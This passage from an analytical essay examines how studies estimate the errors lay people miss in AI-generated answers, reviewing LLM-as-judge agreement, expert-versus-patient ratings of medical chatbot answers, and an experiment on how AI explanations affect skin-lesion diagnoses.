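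Multiplying this miss rate by the error rate gives a missed-error share of about 20%. This is only a rough estimate for that 2023 model, because the 39% miss rate comes from just five incorrect answers. The participants also weren't lay raters, since eight of the 12 called themselves proficient programmers. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in answers about it.

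That result comes from too few people to show that expertise is useless, and the participants rated their own familiarity. Self-ratings can be poor evidence of skill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Workers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time and the others 69.0%, while a local group of students with relevant training scored 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment site's wording didn't make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. A study that relies on people to identify themselves as experts may find no gap only because both of its groups are lay raters.

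### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Popov and colleagues estimate in *Beyond Prompts* that having one professional rate 10,000 translated passages costs about $48,920, compared with $6,500 for an untrained rater and $1,720 for their most elaborate AI system. Developers therefore often use a language model as the rater. But the model may make the same mistakes as either the professionals or the untrained raters it is supposed to help compare, which could distort an estimate of missed errors.

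*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts and lay people on 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each answered every question, and GPT-4 judged which answer was better. Ten registered dietitians also judged the diet answers, ten clinical psychologists judged the mental health answers, and ten lay people judged the answers in each subject. GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time in both subjects, but only 64% of the time with dietitians and 60% with psychologists. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with dietitians to 68% and with psychologists to 64%, and lowered its agreement with lay people to 76%.

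The specialists agreed with each other only 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so a judge could hardly have reached 100%. The sample also seems small, because all the judge's percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if each were a count out of 25 questions. In that case, 80% and 64% differ by only four questions. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but that result seems to require many more than 25 independent judgments.

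Some of the disagreement was about errors. One dietitian objected to an answer that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes, and the judge often missed problems of this kind. The disagreement was also about style, because the judge preferred detailed answers and the specialists often wanted short ones that wouldn't overwhelm a client. On the question of which answer was more accurate, the judge agreed with psychologists 80% of the time and with dietitians 56%. The disagreement with psychologists may therefore have been mostly about style, and the disagreement with dietitians more about facts, though these figures come from even fewer comparisons.

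The judge probably agreed with lay people because developers train models largely on lay preferences, though the experiment didn't test this. Newer models don't necessarily behave this way. The best system in *Beyond Prompts*, which combines Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 60.3% of the errors that professional linguists had marked, more than another linguist did. But performance depended heavily on the instructions. With instructions from earlier research, GPT-5.4 alone found 24.6% of the errors and looked worse than an untrained bilingual. With the team's own instructions, which included examples that professionals had annotated, it found 51.5% and looked better than a professional.

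Suppose a model replaces the experts in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, where lay raters accept 120 of the 200 wrong ones. If the model also accepts 90 of those 120, comparing verdicts answer by answer reveals only 30 of the errors that lay raters missed, or 3% of all answers instead of 12%. The other 90 look like correct answers that everyone accepts. If the model instead replaces the lay raters, and catches 60% of errors where they catch 35%, the public would seem much harder to fool than it is. In either role, a team would need to compare the model with the people it replaces on a sample of the same answers, and do so again whenever the model or its prompt changes.

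## Patients and doctors rating the same medical answers

Medicine is a good place to try the method because patients already take their questions to chatbots and specialists can check the replies. Armbruster and colleagues, whose study supplied the gallstone example, came close to doing this. They took 100 questions from the German website, 20 each from injury care, general surgery, ear, nose and throat medicine, paediatrics and internal medicine. One of the site's doctors had already answered each question. In August 2023 the team asked GPT-4 to answer the same questions as a physician would, then deleted phrases that revealed the source.

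Sixty-four patients rated the answers, with about 20 ratings per answer. Three specialists in the relevant field rated the same answers. Both groups rated empathy and usefulness from one to five stars. Only the specialists rated correctness and judged whether an answer contained potentially harmful advice.

The specialists flagged 16 of GPT-4's answers. They gave these an average of 3.93 stars for usefulness and 3.84 for correctness, compared with 4.59 and 4.62 for the other 84. The patients' usefulness ratings averaged 4.04 overall and did not differ between the flagged answers and the rest.

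The gap between the average ratings is in the wrong direction to reveal missed errors, although the finding seems to strongly support comparing expert and lay ratings. Weighting the specialists' two usefulness scores by the number of answers gives an average of about 4.48, so the patients rated the answers 0.4 stars lower than the specialists did. Someone who had only the averages would have seen no sign of missed errors. The team found the problem by splitting the answers by whether a specialist had flagged them.

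### How many specialists have to object

"The specialists flagged 16 answers" hides a decision about what counts as a flag. For 15 of the answers, only one of the three specialists saw potential harm. Two specialists flagged one further answer, and no answer drew three flags. The share of harmful answers therefore depends on the rule for combining the verdicts:

| Rule | Count | Harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- |
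| Any flag is enough | 16 of 100 answers | 16% |
| Every judgment counts separately | 17 of 300 judgments | 5.7% |
| Two of the three must flag | 1 of 100 answers | 1% |

Even if patients accepted every harmful answer, the missed-error share could be any of these three figures. A 2026 review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, describes the specialists as rating "a small number" of the answers as potentially harmful. That description is fair if the figure is one in 100 but debatable if it is 16 in 100.

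Armbruster and colleagues report potential harm in about 5% of cases for GPT-4 and 16.6% for the website's doctors, apparently counting each judgment separately. GPT-4's 16% in the first row follows a different counting rule, so a reader could easily compare it with the doctors' 16.6% and wrongly conclude that the two were equally risky.

The specialists also hardly agreed about which answers were harmful. If each had flagged 5.7% of the answers at random, about 15 answers would have had one flag and one would have had two, which is almost exactly what happened. Pairs of specialists gave the same verdict on 89% of the answers on average, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about zero.

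The flags are still useful. The objection to the gallstone advice rests on a published guideline and would be valid even if two other surgeons had missed the point. But most of the flags concerned too much or too little diagnosis or treatment, or too little explanation for the patient, and competent doctors can differ about all of these. A flag from only one specialist could reflect a real danger that the others missed or unusual caution.

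Some evidence suggests that majority votes discard real errors. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, asked physicians and specialists in health equity to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model made by Google. Bias included medical claims that are inaccurate for some groups of people. The team tried nine questions that had drawn racial misconceptions from other chatbots, and Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged the answer, so a majority vote in either group would have passed it.

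On a larger set of 240 questions, with three ratings per answer from each group, the physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their individual ratings and the equity specialists in 22.0%. Under majority voting, these figures dropped to 1.7% and 8.0%, so the specialists' rate went from roughly three times the physicians' to nearly five times.

No rule is simply the right one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and three specialists work independently. Each spots 40% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

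| Rule | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any flag is enough | 78 | 53 | 13.1% |
| One specialist alone | 40 | 18 | 5.8% |
| Two of the three must flag | 35 | 1 | 3.6% |

The true figure is 10%, and all three rules misestimate it. Counting an answer as harmful if any expert flags it catches most of the harmful answers, but two in five of the flagged answers are harmless. Majority voting flags almost no harmless answers but misses 65 harmful ones, which are then counted as safe answers that patients were right to accept. Statistical methods can correct for expert error, but they need some estimate of how often experts make mistakes.

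A lone flag is better treated as a reason to look at the answer again. The specialist who raised it can explain the objection, and the other two can say whether they accept it. Discussion greatly improved agreement among the researchers in OpenAI's summarisation study, and discussing 16 answers would not take long.

### Helpful is a different question from correct

Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients couldn't recognise potentially dangerous advice. Their data don't quite establish this, because they never asked patients whether the advice was dangerous. They asked, "Would the response to this question have helped you?" Someone could say yes to the reassuring gallstone advice without considering whether it was correct, or even while suspecting that it left something out. The patients were also reading about strangers' complaints, which gave them less reason to scrutinise the details.

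The study shows that patients' ratings of usefulness did not track how harmful the answers were, which is worrying for anyone who trains a model on such ratings. But it did not count the errors patients missed, and converting their star ratings into a miss rate would require guessing how many stars mean that a patient believed the answer. Asking patients the same correctness question as the specialists would have avoided this problem with little extra effort.

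The specialists' ratings have a second flaw. The same people flagged answers as harmful and scored them for usefulness and correctness. A doctor who has decided that an answer could hurt someone is unlikely to give it a top score, so part of the drop in scores for flagged answers just reflects the judgment that they were harmful.

The specialists who flagged an answer may have been the only ones who marked it down, while their colleagues in the same specialty noticed no more than the patients did. The 16 flagged answers received 48 correctness scores, 17 from specialists who had flagged the answer and 31 from specialists who hadn't. If those 31 scores averaged 4.62, the same as for unflagged answers, the other 17 must have averaged about 2.4 to bring the overall average down to 3.84. On the study's scale, 2 means "mostly incorrect" and 3 means "partially correct", so 2.4 is a believable score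 from someone who objects to an answer.

The individual scores would settle this. A cleaner design would have one panel of doctors flag the answers and a second panel, unaware of the flags, score them alongside the patients. If the second panel still scored the flagged answers lower than the rest and the patients didn't, medical training would be the likely reason.

### When "low accuracy" includes "maybe"

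Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked lay people a more relevant question. They collected 150 questions from HealthTap, an American site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians voted "yes", "maybe" or "no" on whether each AI answer was accurate. The team classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

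They then took 30 answers from each group, plus 30 written by HealthTap's doctors, and showed ten of these answers, chosen at random, to each of about 100 people recruited online. The participants didn't know who or what had written each answer.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
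| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The high-accuracy answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on validity and trustworthiness, but the differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. In a separate experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer only about half the time, so deference to a machine can't explain the high scores.

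Putting these figures into the formulas requires assuming that every low-accuracy answer is wrong and that "valid" means accepted. The miss rate would then be 87% and the false-alarm rate 5%. With an error rate of 44%, the missed-error share would be 38% and the rating gap 35 or 36 percentage points. The two are close because participants rejected few of the good answers.

But a low-accuracy answer was not necessarily wrong. The team gave three points for a "yes", two for a "maybe" and one for a "no", and classed an answer as low accuracy if its four votes totaled nine or less. One "yes" and three "maybes" make nine, so an answer that no physician called inaccurate could end up in the same group as one that all four rejected. The paper also gives two conflicting versions of the rule. Three "yes" votes and one "no" total ten, which is high accuracy by points, but the main text says that a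 high-accuracy answer has no "no" votes.

One HealthTap question shows how a "maybe" might come about. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The site's doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A strict grader would mark that answer wrong, but a lenient one could call it vague.

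If only half of the low-accuracy answers were really wrong, the error rate would be 22%. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been wrong, so the miss rate would be between 74% and 100% and the missed-error share between 16% and 22%. People would still have accepted most of the wrong answers, but the estimated number of wrong answers they accepted would fall by about half.

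The physicians' votes may also have been too harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers too, again knowing the source, and scored the AI's answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Differences between the two groups of physicians could explain some of this. But if the experts were prejudiced against AI, the apparent error rate would be too high, and lay participants who did not share the prejudice would seem to have missed errors.

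More recent results are a little more favorable to lay readers. *But it sounded confident* (2026) reports that people often, though not always, identified inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, and that they were more likely to miss errors when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Confident or tentative phrasing made little difference, which seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' findings on moral reasoning. However, participants generally rated the chatbot as confident with either phrasing, so the tentative version may not have sounded tentative.

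### Asking both groups about accuracy

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 263 questions from a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, an incurable condition that includes Crohn's disease. It paired the handbook's answers, mostly written by doctors, with new ones from GPT-3.5. Three specialists and three patients with the disease scored both answers for accuracy, using the same definition and five-point scale, so both groups were answering the same question.

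The physicians rated the handbook's answers as more accurate, and the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate. Both differences were statistically significant. When Yan and colleagues pooled the two groups, the differences cancelled out, with averages of 4.11 for the handbook and 4.12 for ChatGPT.

If ChatGPT made mistakes that only specialists could see, they would produce this pattern, and the paper gives that explanation. Alternatively, patients may have mistaken thoroughness for accuracy. Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete, and its completeness and accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.76. A patient who can't check a dose can still see that an answer includes more information. Patients would be overrating the answers under either explanation, but only the first involves errors in the answers.

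The small number of raters is a bigger concern. The significance tests compare averages across 263 questions, so they are good evidence that these three patients would favour ChatGPT on similar questions, but they provide very little evidence about what other patients would favour. The three physicians are also co-authors of the paper, and two evaluators admitted towards the end that they could tell the two styles apart.

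If expertise mainly helps people to notice errors, the better-trained group should give lower scores. De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *When AI speaks like a specialist*, found the reverse, also for bowel disease. Six gastroenterologists who specialised in the disease and six who didn't rated answers to 25 common patient questions, some by GPT-4 and some by two specialists. The specialists' average for accuracy was 4.44 and the others' was 3.96. (The paper's discussion describes the specialists as the more critical group, which contradicts its own results.)

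The general gastroenterologists rated the answers lower on average than the specialists did, a gap of −0.48, which could be due to false alarms. They may have marked answers down when they weren't sure, while the specialists recognised them as standard practice. This is only a guess, because the averages combine the AI's answers with the human ones and the study has no independent check on which were right. But it is plausible, and lay people could easily do the same with advice that sounds odd to them.

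People also don't necessarily get steadily better at spotting errors as they gain experience. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that clinicians, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a drug-advice service at a German university hospital. Three doctors judged whether GPT-3.5's answers and the service's own contained factual errors.

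| Evaluator | Experience | GPT-3.5 answers with an error | Physician answers with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Beginner" | 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| "Advanced" | 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| "Expert" | 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

If the expert is the reference standard, the rating gap for GPT-3.5's answers is 10 points for the beginner and 23 points for the colleague with three more years of practice. This probably doesn't mean that experience makes doctors worse at noticing errors, because the study had only one person at each level and can't separate experience from personal strictness. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.486 for these judgments, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want.

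The definition of an error also varied. Krichevsky and colleagues inferred from the evaluators' comments that the evaluators had partly treated omissions as errors, which may be why the physicians' answers did so badly with the expert. Some of GPT-3.5's mistakes were much cruder, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A simple error count gives that mistake the same weight as a missing caveat. The evaluators also recognised the AI's answers in 209 of 210 cases, so they weren't really blinded and may have read those answers more suspiciously.

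### When the public objects more than the experts

Pfohl and colleagues used the same form to ask physicians, equity specialists and members of the public whether an answer contained bias and, if so, of what kind. By majority vote, the physicians found bias in 4 of 238 answers, the equity specialists in 19 and the public in 50.

With the equity specialists as the experts, the rating gap is −13 percentage points. The limits derived earlier for group averages put the missed-error share between 0% and 8%, so the public may have caught all or none of the 19 answers the specialists flagged. The totals do show that the public flagged at least 31 answers that the specialists passed.

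It is hard to say whether those 31 are false alarms, because the study had no ground truth. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may have brought a wider range of perspectives, or may have reported bias out of caution when a question needed expertise they lacked. Younger participants reported more bias than older ones, and Black participants more than White ones. A pharmacologist's opinion on a drug dose should outweigh a patient's, but the person a stereotype describes may be the better judge of it, and calling that person a lay rater assumes they are less qualified.

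The choice of experts matters nearly as much as the choice between experts and lay people. Using the physicians instead of the equity specialists as the reference standard lowers the error rate from 8% to under 2%. The form asked about bias, which most physicians did not train in, though they would otherwise be a natural choice for rating medical answers. Choosing a reference standard is simpler for skin diagnosis, covered in the next section, because a biopsy can settle what a lesion is.

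### Low agreement about good answers

All of these studies used models that are now old. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and the AI summaries in Google Search. German patient organisations supplied 80 questions, 20 for each of four diseases, including lupus. Five rheumatologists rated all the answers, and five patients with each disease rated the answers about that disease.

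The physicians' average ratings for medical correctness ranged from 1.23 to 1.98, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate). Patients put Gemini first in 59% of their rankings and physicians in 63%. Both groups most often put Google last, partly because it gave no answer to eight questions and the team automatically ranked it last for those.

Individual ratings agreed only weakly, and the physicians were no more consistent with each other than the patients were. The intraclass correlation for a single physician was 0.109, so only about a tenth of the variation in one rheumatologist's ratings reflected differences between answers that the others would also see. For a single patient, it ranged from 0.068 to 0.204, depending on the disease.

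Much of the low agreement is probably because nearly all the answers were good, which lowers the intraclass correlation even when raters are careful. But low agreement makes missed errors harder to estimate whatever its cause. If one rheumatologist marks an answer down and four don't, we can't tell from the ratings whether the answer contains a subtle error or the rheumatologists just have different opinions. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining objections will be of this kind.

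Kremer and colleagues asked physicians about correctness and patients about trustworthiness, so a patient's favourable score for an incorrect answer would again be ambiguous. Averaging ratings from more physicians would reduce the noise. With five, the correlation rises to 0.379. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching 0.75 on these answers would take about 25 rheumatologists, though a set with more bad answers would need fewer.

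## The skin-diagnosis experiment: how explanations mislead lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's explanation changes people's willingness to follow its answer, using photographs of skin conditions with verified diagnoses. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the 2025 preprint contains the detailed tables.

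In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They had learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours, from a tutorial. The team trained an image classifier to predict the diagnosis and chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten of each person's 12 and wrong about two.

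The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four ways of presenting the prediction. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could interpret images. The team also randomized whether participants answered alone before seeing the AI's prediction or saw it from the start.

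Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points, compared with less than one point on melanomas. The average also hides a large difference between right and wrong predictions:

| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) |
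| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

### Deriving the persuasion effect

With only two possible diagnoses, anyone who accepts a wrong prediction gets the case wrong and anyone who rejects it gets the case right. The miss rate is therefore 100% minus the accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong. Some people would have chosen the same wrong diagnosis without any AI. If b is their share in percent, the miss rate is b + 14.6 for people who saw only the prediction and its confidence, and b + 21.1 for people who also read an explanation. Because chance decided who saw what, b should be about the same in both groups, and it cancels out:

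persuasion effect = (b + 21.1) − (b + 14.6) = 6.5 percentage points

This is the increase in the miss rate caused by presenting the same wrong answers with an explanation.

A rating gap can't provide this number, because ratings of a single version don't show how many of the errors people would have missed even without the explanation. Here, a wrong prediction with no explanation already accounted for 14.6 of the 21.1 points lost, more than two-thirds, so it would have been a serious mistake to blame the whole loss on GPT-4V's writing. Experts also differ from lay people in training, age, confidence and much else, any of which could contribute to a gap. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, except for what they see on the screen.

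But the estimate is imprecise. The before-and-after figures can only come from people who first answered alone, roughly half of the 623. If the team divided them evenly among the types of presentation, about 78 people saw each one, and each person judged only two wrong predictions. After adjusting for factors such as age, gender and experience with AI, Xu and colleagues estimate that the explanation led to an extra loss of 6.2 points when the AI was wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 1.3, so the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.108).

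The paper's text instead emphasises an adjusted figure of 4.8 points, which is significant (p = 0.035). The table behind this figure compares right advice with wrong advice. The figure therefore combines the extra harm from explaining wrong predictions with the extra benefit from explaining right ones, so it does not measure the persuasion effect alone. It is also puzzlingly small, because the averages above imply a combined difference of 6.5 + 4.8 = 11.3 points, and another of the paper's models gives exactly that (p = 0.032). Both models support the view that explanations made lay people follow the AI more, but the evidence that explanations made wrong predictions more convincing is weaker.

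### A persuasive explanation can still help on average

The explanations misled people about wrong predictions, but they also stopped people from rejecting right ones. Compared with a bare prediction, an explanation added 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI was right and removed 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the explanation improves overall accuracy when:

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p)

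This holds when p is above about 58%. The classifier was right 83% of the time in the experiment, so lay people who read explanations gained 7.7 points from the AI, compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the prediction. The missed-error share still rose by about 1.1 points, because one prediction in six was wrong and the miss rate on those was 6.5 percentage points higher.

Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, making a similar point about the AI's help in general. Wrong predictions hurt lay people more than right ones helped, and accuracy improved overall because the team had trained a very good classifier. A hospital that connected the same interface to a poor classifier could make its users worse off.

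Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Someone who mistakes a mole for a melanoma may have an unnecessary appointment, while someone who mistakes a melanoma for a mole may leave a cancer untreated. The 21.1 points combine both mistakes, so the break-even figure of 58% shouldn't determine whether an app shows explanations.

### Explanations for someone else's answer

The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V only explained them. The team sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis and told it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person, following the ABCDE rule. The explanation had to be brief, list only criteria GPT-4V was certain of, skip those without visual evidence and add nothing else. The instructions gave GPT-4V no way to dispute a wrong diagnosis.

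In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just learned that asymmetry was a warning sign, and some moles are asymmetric, so checking the photograph against the explanation could have made the wrong diagnosis seem more likely. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included features that were absent and more often included ambiguous ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

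Poor explanations could be convincing too. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, lay people's accuracy rose by about 11 points more with a written explanation than with a heat map. Following the AI led them to the right answer in these cases, but the quality of its reasoning couldn't have justified their trust.

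Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. The 6.5 points therefore measure the combined effect of the reasons and the wording in one-sided explanations by a 2024 version of GPT-4V. A newer model might mislead people less if it can question the diagnosis, or more if it argues better for a wrong one.

Experiments on other tasks have given mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, with no clear benefit to accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

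*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite effect using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI's answer was wrong, people reached the right one 47.5% of the time with a language model's explanation and 27.5% without. This may be because a careful reader can find a flaw in a logical argument using only the question and the explanation. Lay people lack the experience to judge whether a skin lesion's border is irregular enough to suggest cancer. If so, explanations are most dangerous on questions that require expertise, which are the ones lay people most need help with.

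Asking people which explanations they like won't solve the problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times higher with one explanation format than with another, and users were more likely to rate the first format as helpful.

### Doctors had little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases. With the AI, that figure rose by 21.5 percentage points.

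When the AI was wrong, none of the four presentations changed the physicians' accuracy by more than about two points, and none of the changes was significant. Written explanations also helped physicians least overall, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a bare prediction, although that difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, and suggest that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form a belief.

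This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could not lose 21 points. They could also accept a wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, a physician first writes "ringworm", and the AI predicts pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. If the physician switches to the AI's answer, the AI has misled them, but their accuracy doesn't change because their first answer was also wrong. In the lay task, a person who switched to a wrong prediction always gave up a right answer. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how often the physicians' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

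Xu and colleagues say the two experiments are not directly comparable, because each group had a task suited to its expertise. The contrast between a 21-point loss and almost none therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of medical training. It could reflect training, task difficulty, or the number of possible answers.

### Medical students on the same task

The team also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a closer comparison. It classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Knowing more about skin disease made a similar difference of 7.3 points.

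"Deferential" is a misleading label on such a hard task. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 78% chance of failing both of two cases where the AI was wrong, assuming those cases are no harder than the rest, and would then be counted as deferential. If physicians are better at diagnosis than students, fewer of them would get the label even if both groups paid the AI equal attention. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own (65.8% compared with 72.5%), since less accurate participants are more likely to fail the cases that put them in that group.

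In the preprint, the share of deferential participants was 16.4 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years of clinical experience than among those with one to three years. It was only 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20 years, although that estimate is very uncertain. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes a more orderly pattern, in which resistance to bad advice increases directly with clinical experience.

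A smaller study also suggests that training helps when everyone does the same task. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion uncritically, in radiology residents at two stages of training. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower for the more advanced residents. But only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions of breast scans without seeing the images.

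### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some participants saw the AI's prediction before giving their first answer, then reconsidered after the team hid the prediction. The others first answered alone, then revised their answer with the AI's help. By the end, everyone had seen the same information and made two decisions per photograph.

The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and neither difference was significant. But seeing the AI first could have made people follow more of both its right and wrong answers, leaving overall accuracy unchanged, so Xu and colleagues also compared how many participants in each group were deferential. The label "deferential" is more useful here than in the comparison with students, because random assignment should leave equally skilled people in both groups.

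Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first. Among physicians who read written explanations, it was 19.0 points higher. After adjustment, neither difference was significant, and the physicians' difference shrank to 12.1 points (p = 0.150). Columbia DBMI nevertheless describes clinicians who saw the AI first as noticeably more likely to defer to it, and Zewe relays the suggestion that AI tools should make users commit to a diagnosis before showing them a prediction. That precaution is easy to adopt, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

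*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians diagnosing written cases, found no significant overall difference either between clinicians who consulted an AI before making their own assessment and those who consulted it afterwards. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using only conventional resources. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps were higher when the AI came first. These averages include cases where the AI was right, so making their own assessment first could still have given clinicians some protection against the AI's errors.

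## When medical professionals found fewer errors than students

Photographs of skin lesions can come with verified diagnoses, but someone has to read a long chatbot answer closely to find its mistakes. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports that medical professionals found fewer errors than students did, and students found fewer than AI researchers, even though doctors seem the obvious people to check answers about medicine.

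The study used 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Cecil and Freedman split the answers into sections at the line breaks, and 20 people marked the sections for factual errors. Eight were medical professionals, six were students training for medical professions, and six were AI researchers, the closest the study had to lay raters. In this first round, annotators rarely agreed that a section contained an error. Of the 1,741 sections that made a factual claim and had at least two annotators, they disagreed about 402 and unanimously found an error in six. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.15.

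GPT-5 then searched the same material and flagged 389 sections in which no annotator had found an error. These sections, the 402 disagreements and 43 others, most of which contained planted errors that everyone had missed, made up 834 disputed sections. Another 21 medical experts, recruited as general practitioners, judged the disputed sections and found errors in 692. 156 fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, found errors in 596.

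Here is how the first-round annotators did when judged by the medical experts' rulings, with 95% confidence intervals:

| First-round group | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical professionals | 12% (9–14) | 80% (73–87) |
| Students | 22% (19–26) | 89% (83–93) |
| AI researchers | 37% (29–44) | 90% (84–94) |

The miss rates were therefore 88%, 78% and 63%. The professionals' flags were also the least likely to be right, so they weren't just being more selective. By the fact-checkers' rulings, the groups found 11%, 23% and 35% of errors, which is the same order.

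Other doctors have also missed errors in AI text. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and according to epocrates, they submitted 35% to 45% of those drafts unedited.

### Why the professionals found less

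The most likely reason is that the professionals checked the answers less. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. Cecil and Freedman also suggest this explanation.

The medical experts' rulings suggest that doctors may know enough to recognise many of these errors once something prompts them to look. These doctors also worked from memory, but unlike the first-round professionals, they knew that someone had found a problem with the excerpt in front of them. They saw an error in 65% of the disputed sections before taking the earlier reviewers' comments into account. That figure could be too high, because the experts could change their first answer after reading the comments.

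The source requirement can't explain everything, because it applied equally to students and AI researchers, and the AI researchers still found far more errors. One source is also not much of a check on answers that averaged eight sections. The AI researchers may have had a better idea of where chatbots go wrong, since they worked on a related project.

The groups may also have had different ideas of what to mark. Under the instructions, annotators didn't need to verify references, but 29% of the AI researchers' comments involved citations, and the medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. A professional who skipped this check would have missed such errors. This probably explains only part of the difference, because the AI researchers would still have found very roughly 26% of the errors without their citation comments. The instructions also defined a correct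 section as one "sufficiently accurate to share with the patient". A doctor could reasonably pass a small mistake under that definition, and it would then count as a missed error.

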